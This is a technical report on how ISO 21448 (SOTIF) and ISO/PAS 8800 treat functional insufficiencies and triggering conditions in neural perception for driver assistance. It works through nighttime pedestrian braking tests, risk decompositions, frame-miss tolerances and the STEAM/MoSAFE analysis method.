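# Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions for learned components under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

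## Why a car without faults can still be unsafe

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), is a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which deals with failed parts and software bugs. The newer standard was needed because driver-assistance and self-driving systems steer and brake using information from cameras, radars and trained neural networks, and that information can be wrong even in a car with no defect. A further document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers causes of error specific to AI.

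Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs in the United States by driving them at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road in the dark. The tests varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Each car had one or more forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its 55 trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53. The results table in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), published by IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that ran the tests, shows how much the cars slowed. With low beams and 20 lux on the crosswalk, the level that US federal guidance recommends, the Mazda slowed by 84 percent on average for a dummy in black, and the Honda by 39 percent. When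 the same black clothes had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person, neither car slowed at all under any lighting.

These results don't suggest a broken part, since the same cars braked for the same dummy in other clothes. Kidd and Spivey could not establish the cause, but they suspect that the strips cut the human outline into segments. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. They tested the cars from outside, so it is unknown whether a neural network did the detecting. The Subaru's record makes it hard to argue that the task was beyond 2023 equipment. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similarly mixed results from tests of four vehicles by the motoring association AAA. At night, high-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance and sometimes led to a complete loss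 of detection.

### What ISO 26262 assumes and what ISO 21448 adds

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain its definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. The analysis therefore covers only dangers that arise from such departures. Koopman and Widen write that this approach implicitly assumes that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

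ISO 26262 would have applied if the Mazda's camera had lost power on the approach or a programming error had frozen its image. The standard gives engineers ways to avoid and control random hardware failures and systematic failures. But if the camera worked, the software had no bugs and the detector still did not detect a person wearing reflective strips, there is no fault to find.

ISO (2022) partly closed this gap by changing the definition of hazard while keeping that of risk. It replaced "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour, and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". A hazard is now a potential source of harm caused by the dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, whether or not anything malfunctioned. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either an inadequate specification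 or a limit of technical capability. A triggering condition, which is a condition of the driving scenario, activates it.

ISO divides the possible causes of a hazardous event among several standards, here in shortened form:

| Cause | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
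| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attacks on security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Harm from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a laser beam | Specific standards |

The top two rows are separated by a convention about causes, but the hazard can be the same in both. A car that brakes for no reason is dangerous whether the cause is a short circuit or a misread road sign. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road-safety regulator, uses a single list of vehicle-level hazards for a generic motorway system and sorts only the causes, assigning electronic failures to functional safety, and system limitations and foreseeable misuse to SOTIF. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but justifies the separate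 standard by the different measures they need. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes the additional effort of keeping the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent.

### Driving automation and neural perception

An element is a part of the vehicle's electrical and electronic system, such as a camera or an object detector. The sense-plan-act model groups elements by whether they build a picture of the surroundings, choose a path, or carry it out through steering, brakes and drive. A scenario is a sequence of traffic snapshots linked by actions and events.

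The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is specified to work, such as motorways in dry weather. A system can still be unsafe inside its ODD. Becker and colleagues describe a system on a motorway in good weather, well within its ODD, whose front camera is exposed to more glare than it can handle.

Levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5 and describe how driving is divided between the human and the system. At levels 1 and 2, the driver monitors the road. At level 3, the system monitors it while a user stays ready to take over. From level 4, the system provides its own fallback, and level 5 has no operational design domain (ODD) limit. The scope of ISO 21448 separately mentions emergency braking, which intervenes only briefly.

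Trained networks do much of the sensing. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the perception system turns raw data from cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light) into a list of the objects around the car. Each entry typically has a position and a class, such as pedestrian or cyclist. Detectors usually also attach a confidence score, a number that ranks how strongly the network's output supports the detection. Later software drops entries whose score is too low.

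Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians in images instead of programming rules for it. They collect images in which people have marked and labelled the objects, run the network on them, and measure how far its output lies from the labels. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to reduce the difference, and the process repeats many times. The result is a learned component, an element whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. No written rule determines what it will do with an image unlike those in its training set. Hoss and colleagues report other researchers' conclusion that, apart from defining a training set, nobody can fully specify perception and so nobody can fully verify it, whereas ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a specification for all functionality.

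The object list can omit a road user, include an object that isn't there, classify a pedestrian as a cyclist, or underestimate a vehicle's speed. In the forerunner of the present standard, ISO (2019) singled out erroneous values that a subsystem reports with high confidence, because a design may ignore low-confidence ones. But a design that ignores detections below a confidence threshold also drops a real pedestrian from the list if the pedestrian's score falls below it.

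The cause can also lie outside the network. In one of ISO's examples from 2019, an algorithm detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the object because its speed is implausible for a pedestrian. Each step works as designed. The remedy in the example is a second braking system with sensing and processing independent of the first.

### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

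| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

In the SOTIF sense, whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the car. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked vehicles, which becomes hazardous only if the approaching car behaves hazardously. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian crossing at night in reflective strips was a hazardous scenario for the Honda and the Mazda, but a harmless one for the Subaru in all but one trial.

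"Known" is also relative to the people who design the system. Outsiders cannot tell whether Honda's or Mazda's engineers knew about the strips before January 2025. If they did not, the tests moved that scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, as the standard intends. Developers use analysis, simulation and road testing to find unknown hazardous scenarios. They then improve the function, or restrict its use, until the car handles each scenario safely or no longer meets it with the function switched on. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies this scheme in simulation. A generated layout that makes the navigation software violate its safety limits counts as an Area 3 discovery, which engineers move to Area 2 and then, with a suitable mitigation, to Area 1.

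The search is hard because a scenario can be unknown in two ways. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), it may contain a factor that nobody had considered, or it may combine familiar factors, such as darkness, a person crossing and reflective strips, in an unfamiliar way. Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables to help analysts brainstorm, which allow 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million triples. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but there are still too many to check. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would ever empty Area 3.

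Shrinking the hazardous areas is also only a proxy for reducing risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area in ISO's diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer can remove a hundred rare and mild scenarios and leave one that is common and deadly. In the end, the developer must argue that the remaining risk is low enough, and for scenarios nobody has identified, that argument is statistical.

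Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct ISO's worked example of an emergency braking system that might brake without cause. Such braking should be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles together cover a distance M in a year and have A rear-end collisions, the benchmark is one event per distance B = M/A. The example treats false braking as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. A car that only just met the benchmark would then have a probability of e<sup>−τ/B</sup> of driving a test distance τ without any false braking. This probability falls to 5 percent when τ is about 3B, so a developer who wants 95 percent confidence that a car meets the benchmark has to drive it roughly that far without a single event.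 Betschinske and colleagues note that this kind of derivation leads to infeasible test distances for higher levels of automation, and they found no alternative that could fully replace road testing.

Koopman and Widen object to a premise behind this approach, that developers can write a complete enough specification before the car goes on sale. The current edition of ISO 21448 does at least require field monitoring after release, which its predecessor did not.

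### Editions of the standard

That forerunner was ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO published it on 9 January 2019, mainly for emergency braking and automation levels 1 and 2. It used the terms "triggering events" and "performance limitations", which still appear in the research literature. "Event" was an awkward choice because ISO defined it as an occurrence at a certain place and a particular point in time, which describes a falling tree better than a lasting condition such as an hour of low sun.

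ISO then published the full 181-page standard in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify the hazard model, replaced "triggering event" with "triggering condition", and added the clause on the operation phase.

ISO registered a second edition of ISO 21448 as a project on 14 October 2025. It has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026, the latest recorded step as of early December, and the 2022 text stays in force until the new edition replaces it. ISO's working group on functional safety is responsible for the revision, according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and the third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is in working draft, which gives ISO an opportunity to bring the two frameworks closer together. The published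 scope of the new ISO 21448 still matches the 2022 wording, including the exclusion of faults that ISO 26262 covers.

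## How a condition on the road leads to harm

ISO 21448 describes an accident that happens without a system fault as a causal chain. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, the affected element produces an output insufficiency, the car behaves hazardously, a hazardous event occurs, and someone may be harmed. For example, a car with a level 2 system, which steers and brakes while the driver monitors the road, is travelling at 50 km/h at night when a pedestrian with reflective strips on the arms and legs starts to cross 40 m ahead. The object detector doesn't recognise the pedestrian, so the car doesn't brake.

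### The links of the chain

The triggering condition is the combination of darkness, reflective strips and a person crossing. ISO notes that several conditions can build up gradually before anything goes wrong. In its example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, which could include the light on the sign as well as the sign itself.

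The functional insufficiency is the detector's limited ability to recognise a person whose outline the strips break up, assuming this is a limit of capability and not a gap in the specification. It exists on every trip, whether or not anything activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The radar causes no trouble until the car takes a bend with a slower vehicle ahead, which the radar then detects late.

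An activated insufficiency in an element produces an output insufficiency, in this case an object list without the pedestrian. The planning software receives no indication that anything is missing, which is why *TRIM* (2026), a proposal for monitoring detectors while they run, calls such failures silent. ISO uses "output insufficiency" only for elements. If the insufficiency is in the specification of the whole vehicle, for instance because nobody required it to brake for pedestrians at night, the condition leads directly to hazardous behaviour.

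Hazardous behaviour is something the whole car does, in this case continuing at 50 km/h. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that omissions make up an important share of such behaviour. A hazardous event occurs when the resulting hazard coincides with conditions in which it can hurt someone, here a pedestrian in the car's path. If the pedestrian had been on the pavement, the detector could have made the same error without causing a hazardous event. Harm, meaning injury or damage to a person's health, follows only if nobody gains control of the situation in time, for example because the driver doesn't brake and the pedestrian doesn't jump back.

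ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency depend on the term. Putze and colleagues argue that explaining it through its causes or consequences would be circular, which leaves even SOTIF without a clear definition. They instead define a hazard as any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. These definitions avoid the circularity, but a developer still has to decide how late or how weakly a car may brake before its behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO lets the developer make that decision in the acceptance criteria, which can include physical limits.

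### Potential, single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

Suppose engineers find in a laboratory test that the detector misses people wearing reflective strips. ISO would call this a *potential* performance insufficiency, because an insufficiency by definition contributes to hazardous behaviour, and testing the detector alone doesn't establish that the car would fail to brake. The word "potential" applies to triggering conditions in the same way. Without it, every technical limit would count as a safety problem, since every camera has a finite range and every detector misses some frames.

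The rest of the system determines whether the detector's weakness is enough to cause hazardous behaviour. If the camera is the only sensor, the weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once activated. If a radar can also start the braking, the weakness is a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because the car fails to brake only if an insufficiency of the radar is activated as well. Adding a radar doesn't give this protection if the software brakes only when both sensors agree, since a miss by either one is then enough to prevent braking.

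The benefit of a second sensor also depends on whether the two tend to fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) asserts that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) makes the weaker claim that camera and lidar errors should be at most weakly dependent once the atmosphere and the scene are fixed, because light affects a camera but should not affect a lidar. But fog can impair both. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one encounter out of a million. If fog blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the joint rate is at least 100 times as high.

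### Misuse by the driver

Direct misuse is one of two ways driver misuse enters the chain. It contributes to the hazardous behaviour itself, so ISO treats it as a potential triggering condition. For example, a driver might activate a motorway function in town, where the car doesn't react to a stop sign.

Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour, but it makes that behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. In the pedestrian example, the driver might be looking at a phone. A driver-monitoring camera should detect this and issue a warning, but it can have an insufficiency of its own, such as poor performance in a dark cabin. ISO's definition of functional insufficiency therefore also covers an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse.

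Harm then requires an inattentive driver, a condition that makes the monitoring camera fail and a condition that makes the pedestrian detector fail. Darkness can contribute to both technical failures, so the three small probabilities cannot simply be multiplied.

### The chain as a probability

For one particular path from a triggering condition T through an output insufficiency O, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E to harm H, the probability is

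P(T) × P(O | T) × P(B | O, T) × P(E | B, O, T) × P(H | E, B, O, T).

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor needs different evidence:

| Factor | Question in the pedestrian example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P(T) | How often does the car meet someone crossing in reflective strips at night? | Traffic observations from the places and times in which the car will operate |
| P(O \| T) | How often does the detector then miss the person for a dangerous length of time? | Detector tests on recordings that contain the condition |
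| P(B \| O, T) | How often does the car then fail to brake in time? | Analysis of the later software, and tests with artificial detector errors |
| P(E \| B, O, T) | How often is the pedestrian in the car's path? | Traffic data on such encounters |
| P(H \| E, B, O, T) | How often does an injury follow? | Studies of driver reactions and crash statistics by impact speed |

Putze and colleagues use the same decomposition without the separate factor for output insufficiency. They add up the products for all known combinations of condition, behaviour and event. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of harm because it counts overlapping cases more than once. The bound holds only if all harm comes from combinations the developer has identified, so it does not cover the unknown hazardous scenarios of Area 3.

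An annex to ISO 21448 gives a simpler formula, which multiplies the rate of a single hazardous behaviour by probabilities for exposure, lack of control and severity. Putze and colleagues object that the formula omits necessary conditions from those probabilities, leaves out other behaviours that lead to the same harm, and treats field data as independent of the system. A car's route planning, for example, affects how many pedestrians it meets.

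Leaving out these conditions can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path for one thousandth of its driving time. The detector can only miss a pedestrian who is there, so the true value of P(E | B, O, T) might be close to 1. Using one thousandth instead would then understate the risk by a factor of up to a thousand. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation, assuming the two are independent. That assumption fails when the road user who creates the danger is also part of the triggering condition.

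Splitting up the risk can reduce the amount of testing. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a car that must brake for stationary objects. To show with 90 percent confidence that it has less than one collision per million kilometres, they show that objects appear less than once per 1,000 km and that the perception system misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If the true values are half these limits, 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of observed road give at least an 80 percent chance of demonstrating each limit. Testing the whole car to the same confidence would take about 2.3 million km without a collision. The saving depends on the perception samples representing the objects on real roads, including the unusual ones.

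### How many frames the detector can miss

A detector processes a stream of images, and the car usually has time to recover from a single miss. In the example the car travels at 13.9 m/s. We assume its detector processes 20 frames a second, the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after a detection, and they then slow the car at 8 m/s².

The braking distance is v²/2a, or 12.1 m, and the car covers another 2.8 m during the delay. The detector must therefore find the pedestrian by the time the car is 14.8 m away. Since the pedestrian is visible from 40 m, this leaves 25.2 m, which the car covers in 1.81 seconds. The detector can miss the pedestrian in about 36 consecutive frames before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

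Beyond that point, the impact speed rises quickly. If the detector misses 37 frames, the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. If it misses 45 frames, or 0.4 seconds more, the impact speed is about 36 km/h. The margin also depends heavily on the initial speed. At 70 km/h, with everything else unchanged, the detector can miss only 12 frames.

This calculation assumes that the pedestrian stays in the car's path and that one detection is enough to start full braking. Software that waits for three consecutive detections would have two fewer frames to spare. A tracker, which links detections over time, can increase the margin if the detector has already found the object once. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

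*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the danger of a missed object by the braking it would make necessary. For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary object at distance R, with reaction time t, the required deceleration is v²/(2(R − vt)). In the pedestrian example, it rises from 2.6 m/s² at 40 m to 4.1 m/s² after 20 missed frames and 7.9 m/s² after 36. In two public collections of driving recordings, 65 to 93 percent of perception errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Because these are recordings, the errors did not affect how the car drove, and Kaul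 and colleagues don't regard their measure as a substitute for tests in which errors do affect the driving.

An error rate that counts missed frames does not show these differences. Oboril and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses 500 of 1,000 frames, either in one stretch or in a hundred stretches of five. The error rate is 50 percent in both cases. In the pedestrian example, missing five frames is harmless at 40 m, but missing 500 in a row means a collision at full speed.

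Their own estimate has the same problem, which they acknowledge. They ran a lidar-based research detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses spanning 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error and estimated 0.4 hours between serious collisions. Counting the three misses instead would give about 2.4 hours. Neither number applies to a real car, because they used a single academic detector and assumed the worst case for the other vehicle's speed.

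### Misses that share one cause

In the pedestrian example, a collision occurs only if the detector misses the first 37 frames. The probability of this depends less on the detector's overall miss rate than on how the misses cluster. The table compares four hypothetical detectors that each miss 10 percent of all frames.

| How the misses occur | Probability of missing the first 37 frames |
|---|---|
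| Independently in each frame | 10<sup>−37</sup> |
| In random runs averaging 5 frames | about 3 in 100,000 |
| In random runs averaging 20 frames | about 1.6 percent |
| In every frame for one pedestrian in ten, and never for the others | 10 percent |

Independent misses hardly affect safety here, because even a detector that independently missed nine frames out of ten would miss all 37 only about 2 percent of the time. But reflective strips are present for the whole approach, so if they cause the misses, the last row is the most realistic.

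Vaicenavicius and colleagues account for this in their safety argument. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so their errors are not independent even if the software processes each frame separately. Without further knowledge, the developer can only say that the probability of a miss in every frame is no greater than the lowest miss probability for any single frame. The last row of the table reaches this limit. Multiplying the individual probabilities, as if the misses were independent, gives an optimistic figure, which can still help show that a car is unsafe if the system fails even on that assumption.

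The two middle rows use a two-state Markov chain, a random process that switches between "detected" and "missed" with fixed probabilities. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues replaced the perception system of Apollo, an open-source driving program, with the same kind of model and simulated a car approaching and following another vehicle. They varied the average length of the detection gaps separately from the overall share of time the program received a detection, because losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error.

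Such a chain still assumes that every run of misses eventually ends by chance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) handles persistent causes of misses separately, by reserving part of the permitted risk for contexts where detection always fails. In the remaining contexts, it allows conservatively for correlation over time. The same division makes sense for cars, but the developer then needs to know how common the contexts where detection always fails are.

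### STEAM and MoSAFE

ISO's cause-and-effect model includes output insufficiencies but doesn't specify how long they must last to become dangerous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds this. Its SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) defines an error, as ISO 26262 does, as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or specified one. An error sequence is a series of such errors over time, and is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of hazardous sequences, such as all those in which the detector misses an obstacle for more than a certain total time. STEAM has equivalent patterns for the behaviour of the whole vehicle and sorts scenario conditions by their role in the causal chain.

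MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) finds these patterns by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour. It first identifies which lapses in that behaviour would cause a collision, then goes back through the software, one element at a time, to derive the input errors that would produce those lapses. It does this using the weakest precondition, a concept from program verification that means the largest set of inputs that lead to a given result. Because the set is the largest, no error sequence outside it can cause the undesirable result being analysed.

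Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate the method on automatic speed control in a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Normally the car brakes at 1 m/s² for 15 seconds and stops 5 m short of the vehicle. The control software continually recalculates the required braking, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². They inject interruptions into this model, during which the car stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at its maximum speed.

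Interruptions can combine in too many ways to examine individually, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without its proof, that a single interruption can always replace several and cause a faster impact. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4.0 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, while a single interruption at the worst moment needs to last only 2.39 seconds to do the same. This gives a minimum interruption duration for each of ISO 26262's severity classes, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (the most serious injuries, including fatal ones).

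| Severity class | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s |
| S1 | above 5.3 m/s | 2.29 s |
| S2 | above 7.8 m/s | 2.76 s |
| S3 | above 10.3 m/s | 3.57 s |

With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the normal approach takes 150 steps, and a collision is possible only if at least 19 of them lack braking. The control software stops braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle, so the hazardous pattern for the tracker is also at least 19 misses in 150 steps.

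The detector is harder to analyze because the tracker bridges short gaps and some detector misses have no effect. The exact weakest precondition is complicated, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with a larger but simpler set that contains every sequence with at least 19 missed frames out of 150. This is conservative because the tracker can remove misses but never adds any. In the model, a collision requires at least 19 missed frames, though 19 or more might still be harmless.

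The backward derivation stops at the neural network because engineers typically can't specify which images would make it miss a vehicle. Instead, they divide the operating conditions into groups, for example by weather and type of vehicle, and test how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each. They then multiply each group's rate by how often the car encounters those conditions. They can conservatively assume a probability of 1 that the pattern leads to a crash.

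Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that proving safety doesn't require identifying triggering conditions, although ISO asks for it. The cause of a particular miss may be image noise or a feature of the scene that nobody can describe in words. Their statistical alternative avoids that problem, but it has the demanding requirement that the test data represent the road accurately. If pedestrians with reflective strips are rarer in the test data than on the road, the measured miss rate will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the calculation.

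In the same model, some errors are much less dangerous than they appear. If the car always brakes 14 percent less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because the software keeps recalculating and brakes harder later. Even with a 50 percent reduction, it overshoots by less than 2 m, which is within the 5 m gap.

To check the method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied it to WISE-ADS, a working self-driving program with a neural lidar detector, in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to this car and included reaction delays. The model predicted that 16 missed frames in a row would be safe, including 9 that the tracker would bridge. They then injected longer sequences of misses at the worst moment according to the model, running 100 simulations for each length. None of the simulations with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17 percent did with 24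 and all did with 27. The prediction was too cautious mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the interruptions than the model assumed.

If a safety method errs, it should err in this direction. However, the requirement that Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose for the detector uses the simulated threshold, limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames. The model's guarantee covers only up to 16 misses. The evidence for 17 to 23 misses comes from the simulation, and 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 3 percent.

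The basic derivation also ignores delays and assumes that the car measures its own speed and its distance to the obstacle perfectly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima show how to combine missed detections with underestimated speed in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of errors that lead to a failure. They add the two errors' probabilities because both errors are rare and, in their system, independent. They warn that this shortcut is unsuitable when safety relies on redundant elements, because the analysis must then account explicitly for those elements failing at the same time.

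The six modelled scenarios include a vehicle that merges in front and a junction with a stop sign, but none covers steering errors. The method also needs interfaces that engineers can interpret, such as a list of objects. Driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks pass internal numerical representations between their parts, and it is difficult even to say what a missed pedestrian would look like in those representations.

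## Specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency

A detector may miss a pedestrian wearing reflective strips because it cannot recognise such a person, or because its specification did not require it to. ISO 21448 calls the first cause a performance insufficiency and the second a specification insufficiency, and the two need different fixes.

### The definitions and their examples

ISO (2022) defines an insufficiency of specification (or specification insufficiency) as a "specification, possibly incomplete" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes in the same way. Both definitions also cover weaknesses in handling reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse.

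ISO's first example of a specification insufficiency concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If the specification of that distance is incomplete, the car may follow too closely. Engineers might specify the gap for dry roads but not wet ones, for example, and the software would then work as specified but leave the car too close in the rain. The word "possibly" in the definition allows for a specification that is complete but wrong, such as one with a gap that is too short on any road. Koopman and Widen summarise this kind of insufficiency as "incomplete requirements", which is narrower than the definition.

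ISO uses "specification" broadly, to include requirements that engineers derive from the main specification, from the assumptions of other systems or from safety analyses, even if their company doesn't call them specifications. For example, if a team calculates that a camera must recognise pedestrians from 30 m, that requirement is part of the specification.

ISO lists limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation, such as brakes that cannot slow the car enough, as performance insufficiencies. Non-electronic parts can matter too, such as a windscreen whose optical properties affect the camera behind it. Koopman and Widen regard technical limitations as inevitable in any system with external sensors, because such a system has to build its model of the world from limited, incomplete and noisy information.

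Two of ISO's examples involve road signs, one for each type of insufficiency. In the example of a specification insufficiency, a system cannot handle an uncommon sign because its specification does not include that sign. In the other, the emergency braking system described earlier mistakes a sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO classifies this mistake as a performance insufficiency, such as low perception accuracy or misclassification by the algorithm.

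The two cases differ in what the engineers specified. The system was never required to recognise the uncommon sign, so even a flawless implementation would not process it properly, which makes this a specification insufficiency. Braking for a sign is a performance insufficiency because emergency braking is meant for obstacles in the car's path. This explanation assumes that the specification distinguished signs from such obstacles, at least by implication, which is unclear from ISO's example.

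Adding the uncommon sign to the specification may not solve the problem, because tests may then show that the camera or the algorithm isn't good enough to recognise it. A specification insufficiency can therefore hide a performance insufficiency until someone writes the missing requirement and tests against it.

### How the wording changed

In 2019, ISO defined only "performance limitation", meaning insufficiencies in the implementation of the intended functionality. This did not cover gaps in the specification, which had no term of their own. The draft that ISO put to a vote in January 2021 added the term "specification insufficiency" and kept "performance limitation". The 2022 text changed the wording again.

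| | 2021 draft | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Name for a limit of capability | Performance limitation | Performance insufficiency |
| Link to hazardous behaviour | "leading to" | "contributing to" |
| Link to the triggering condition | "in combination with" | "when activated by" |
| Indirect misuse | Not in the definition of specification insufficiency | In both definitions |
| Cruise control example | An unsafe distance can result from a specification insufficiency | An incomplete specification of the distance makes the car follow too closely |
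| Uncommon sign example | The system cannot handle the sign "due to specification gaps" | Adds that the sign is not part of the specification |

The words "contributing to" matter most for cars with several sensors. A multiple-point insufficiency, such as a camera weakness that a radar normally makes up for, doesn't lead to hazardous behaviour by itself. The 2022 wording counts it as a functional insufficiency, which a strict reading of the draft would not. However, a note in the 2022 text still states that functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour "by definition", and refers the reader to the two definitions that no longer use those words.

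"When activated by" makes clear that the insufficiency is the lasting weakness, which "in combination with" left open.

The new name also removes a possible confusion. According to a note in the draft, performance limitations by definition led to hazardous behaviour, although many limitations in the ordinary sense are harmless.

### Insufficiencies of the vehicle and of its elements

The scope clause of ISO 21448 lists only specification insufficiencies at the vehicle level, but both specification and performance insufficiencies at the element level. A note to the definition of functional insufficiency, however, allows both kinds at both levels. In the 2021 draft, the note matched the scope clause, so the mismatch arose in later editing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima follow the note's broader reading.

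The wording is narrower because a car has no technical capability apart from that of its parts, so every limit should be traceable to a sensor, a processor or a brake. But some limits arise only when parts work together. Suppose a radar is specified to detect obstacles from 150 m and the brakes to slow the car at 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 130 km/h, with a delay of half a second before braking, the car needs about 181 m to stop. It will therefore hit a stationary obstacle first detected at 150 m, although both the radar and the brakes meet their specifications.

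Under the scope clause, this is a specification insufficiency, because the chosen range, braking capability and top speed don't fit together. Under the note, it could also be a performance insufficiency of the vehicle. In either case, the developer has to extend the range or lower the speed. The label can still affect who is expected to act, because a supplier whose radar meets its specification has a good argument that the carmaker should solve the problem.

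### A counterfactual test

The definitions do not include a procedure for telling the two kinds apart. The following test is this report's suggestion and not part of the standard: would the danger remain if the element met its written specification perfectly? If so, the specification is insufficient; if not, the element has a performance insufficiency.

It is best to check the specification of the whole vehicle first. If the cruise control specification omits wet roads, a car that meets it perfectly still follows the vehicle ahead too closely in the rain, so the vehicle-level specification is insufficient. In the example of emergency braking for a road sign, a car that met its specification perfectly would not brake, so the vehicle-level specification is sufficient and the cause must lie in an element.

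The same question applies to the elements. Suppose a carmaker requires a car to stop for pedestrians at speeds of up to 70 km/h, and an engineer derives from this that the detector must recognise them from 20 m. If the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, as in the earlier pedestrian example, the car needs 27.5 m to stop. A car that met its vehicle-level specification would stop in time, but if the detector met its own requirement by recognising the pedestrian at 20 m, the car would hit them at about 40 km/h. The derived requirement is insufficient, and training the network to meet it more reliably would not prevent the collision.

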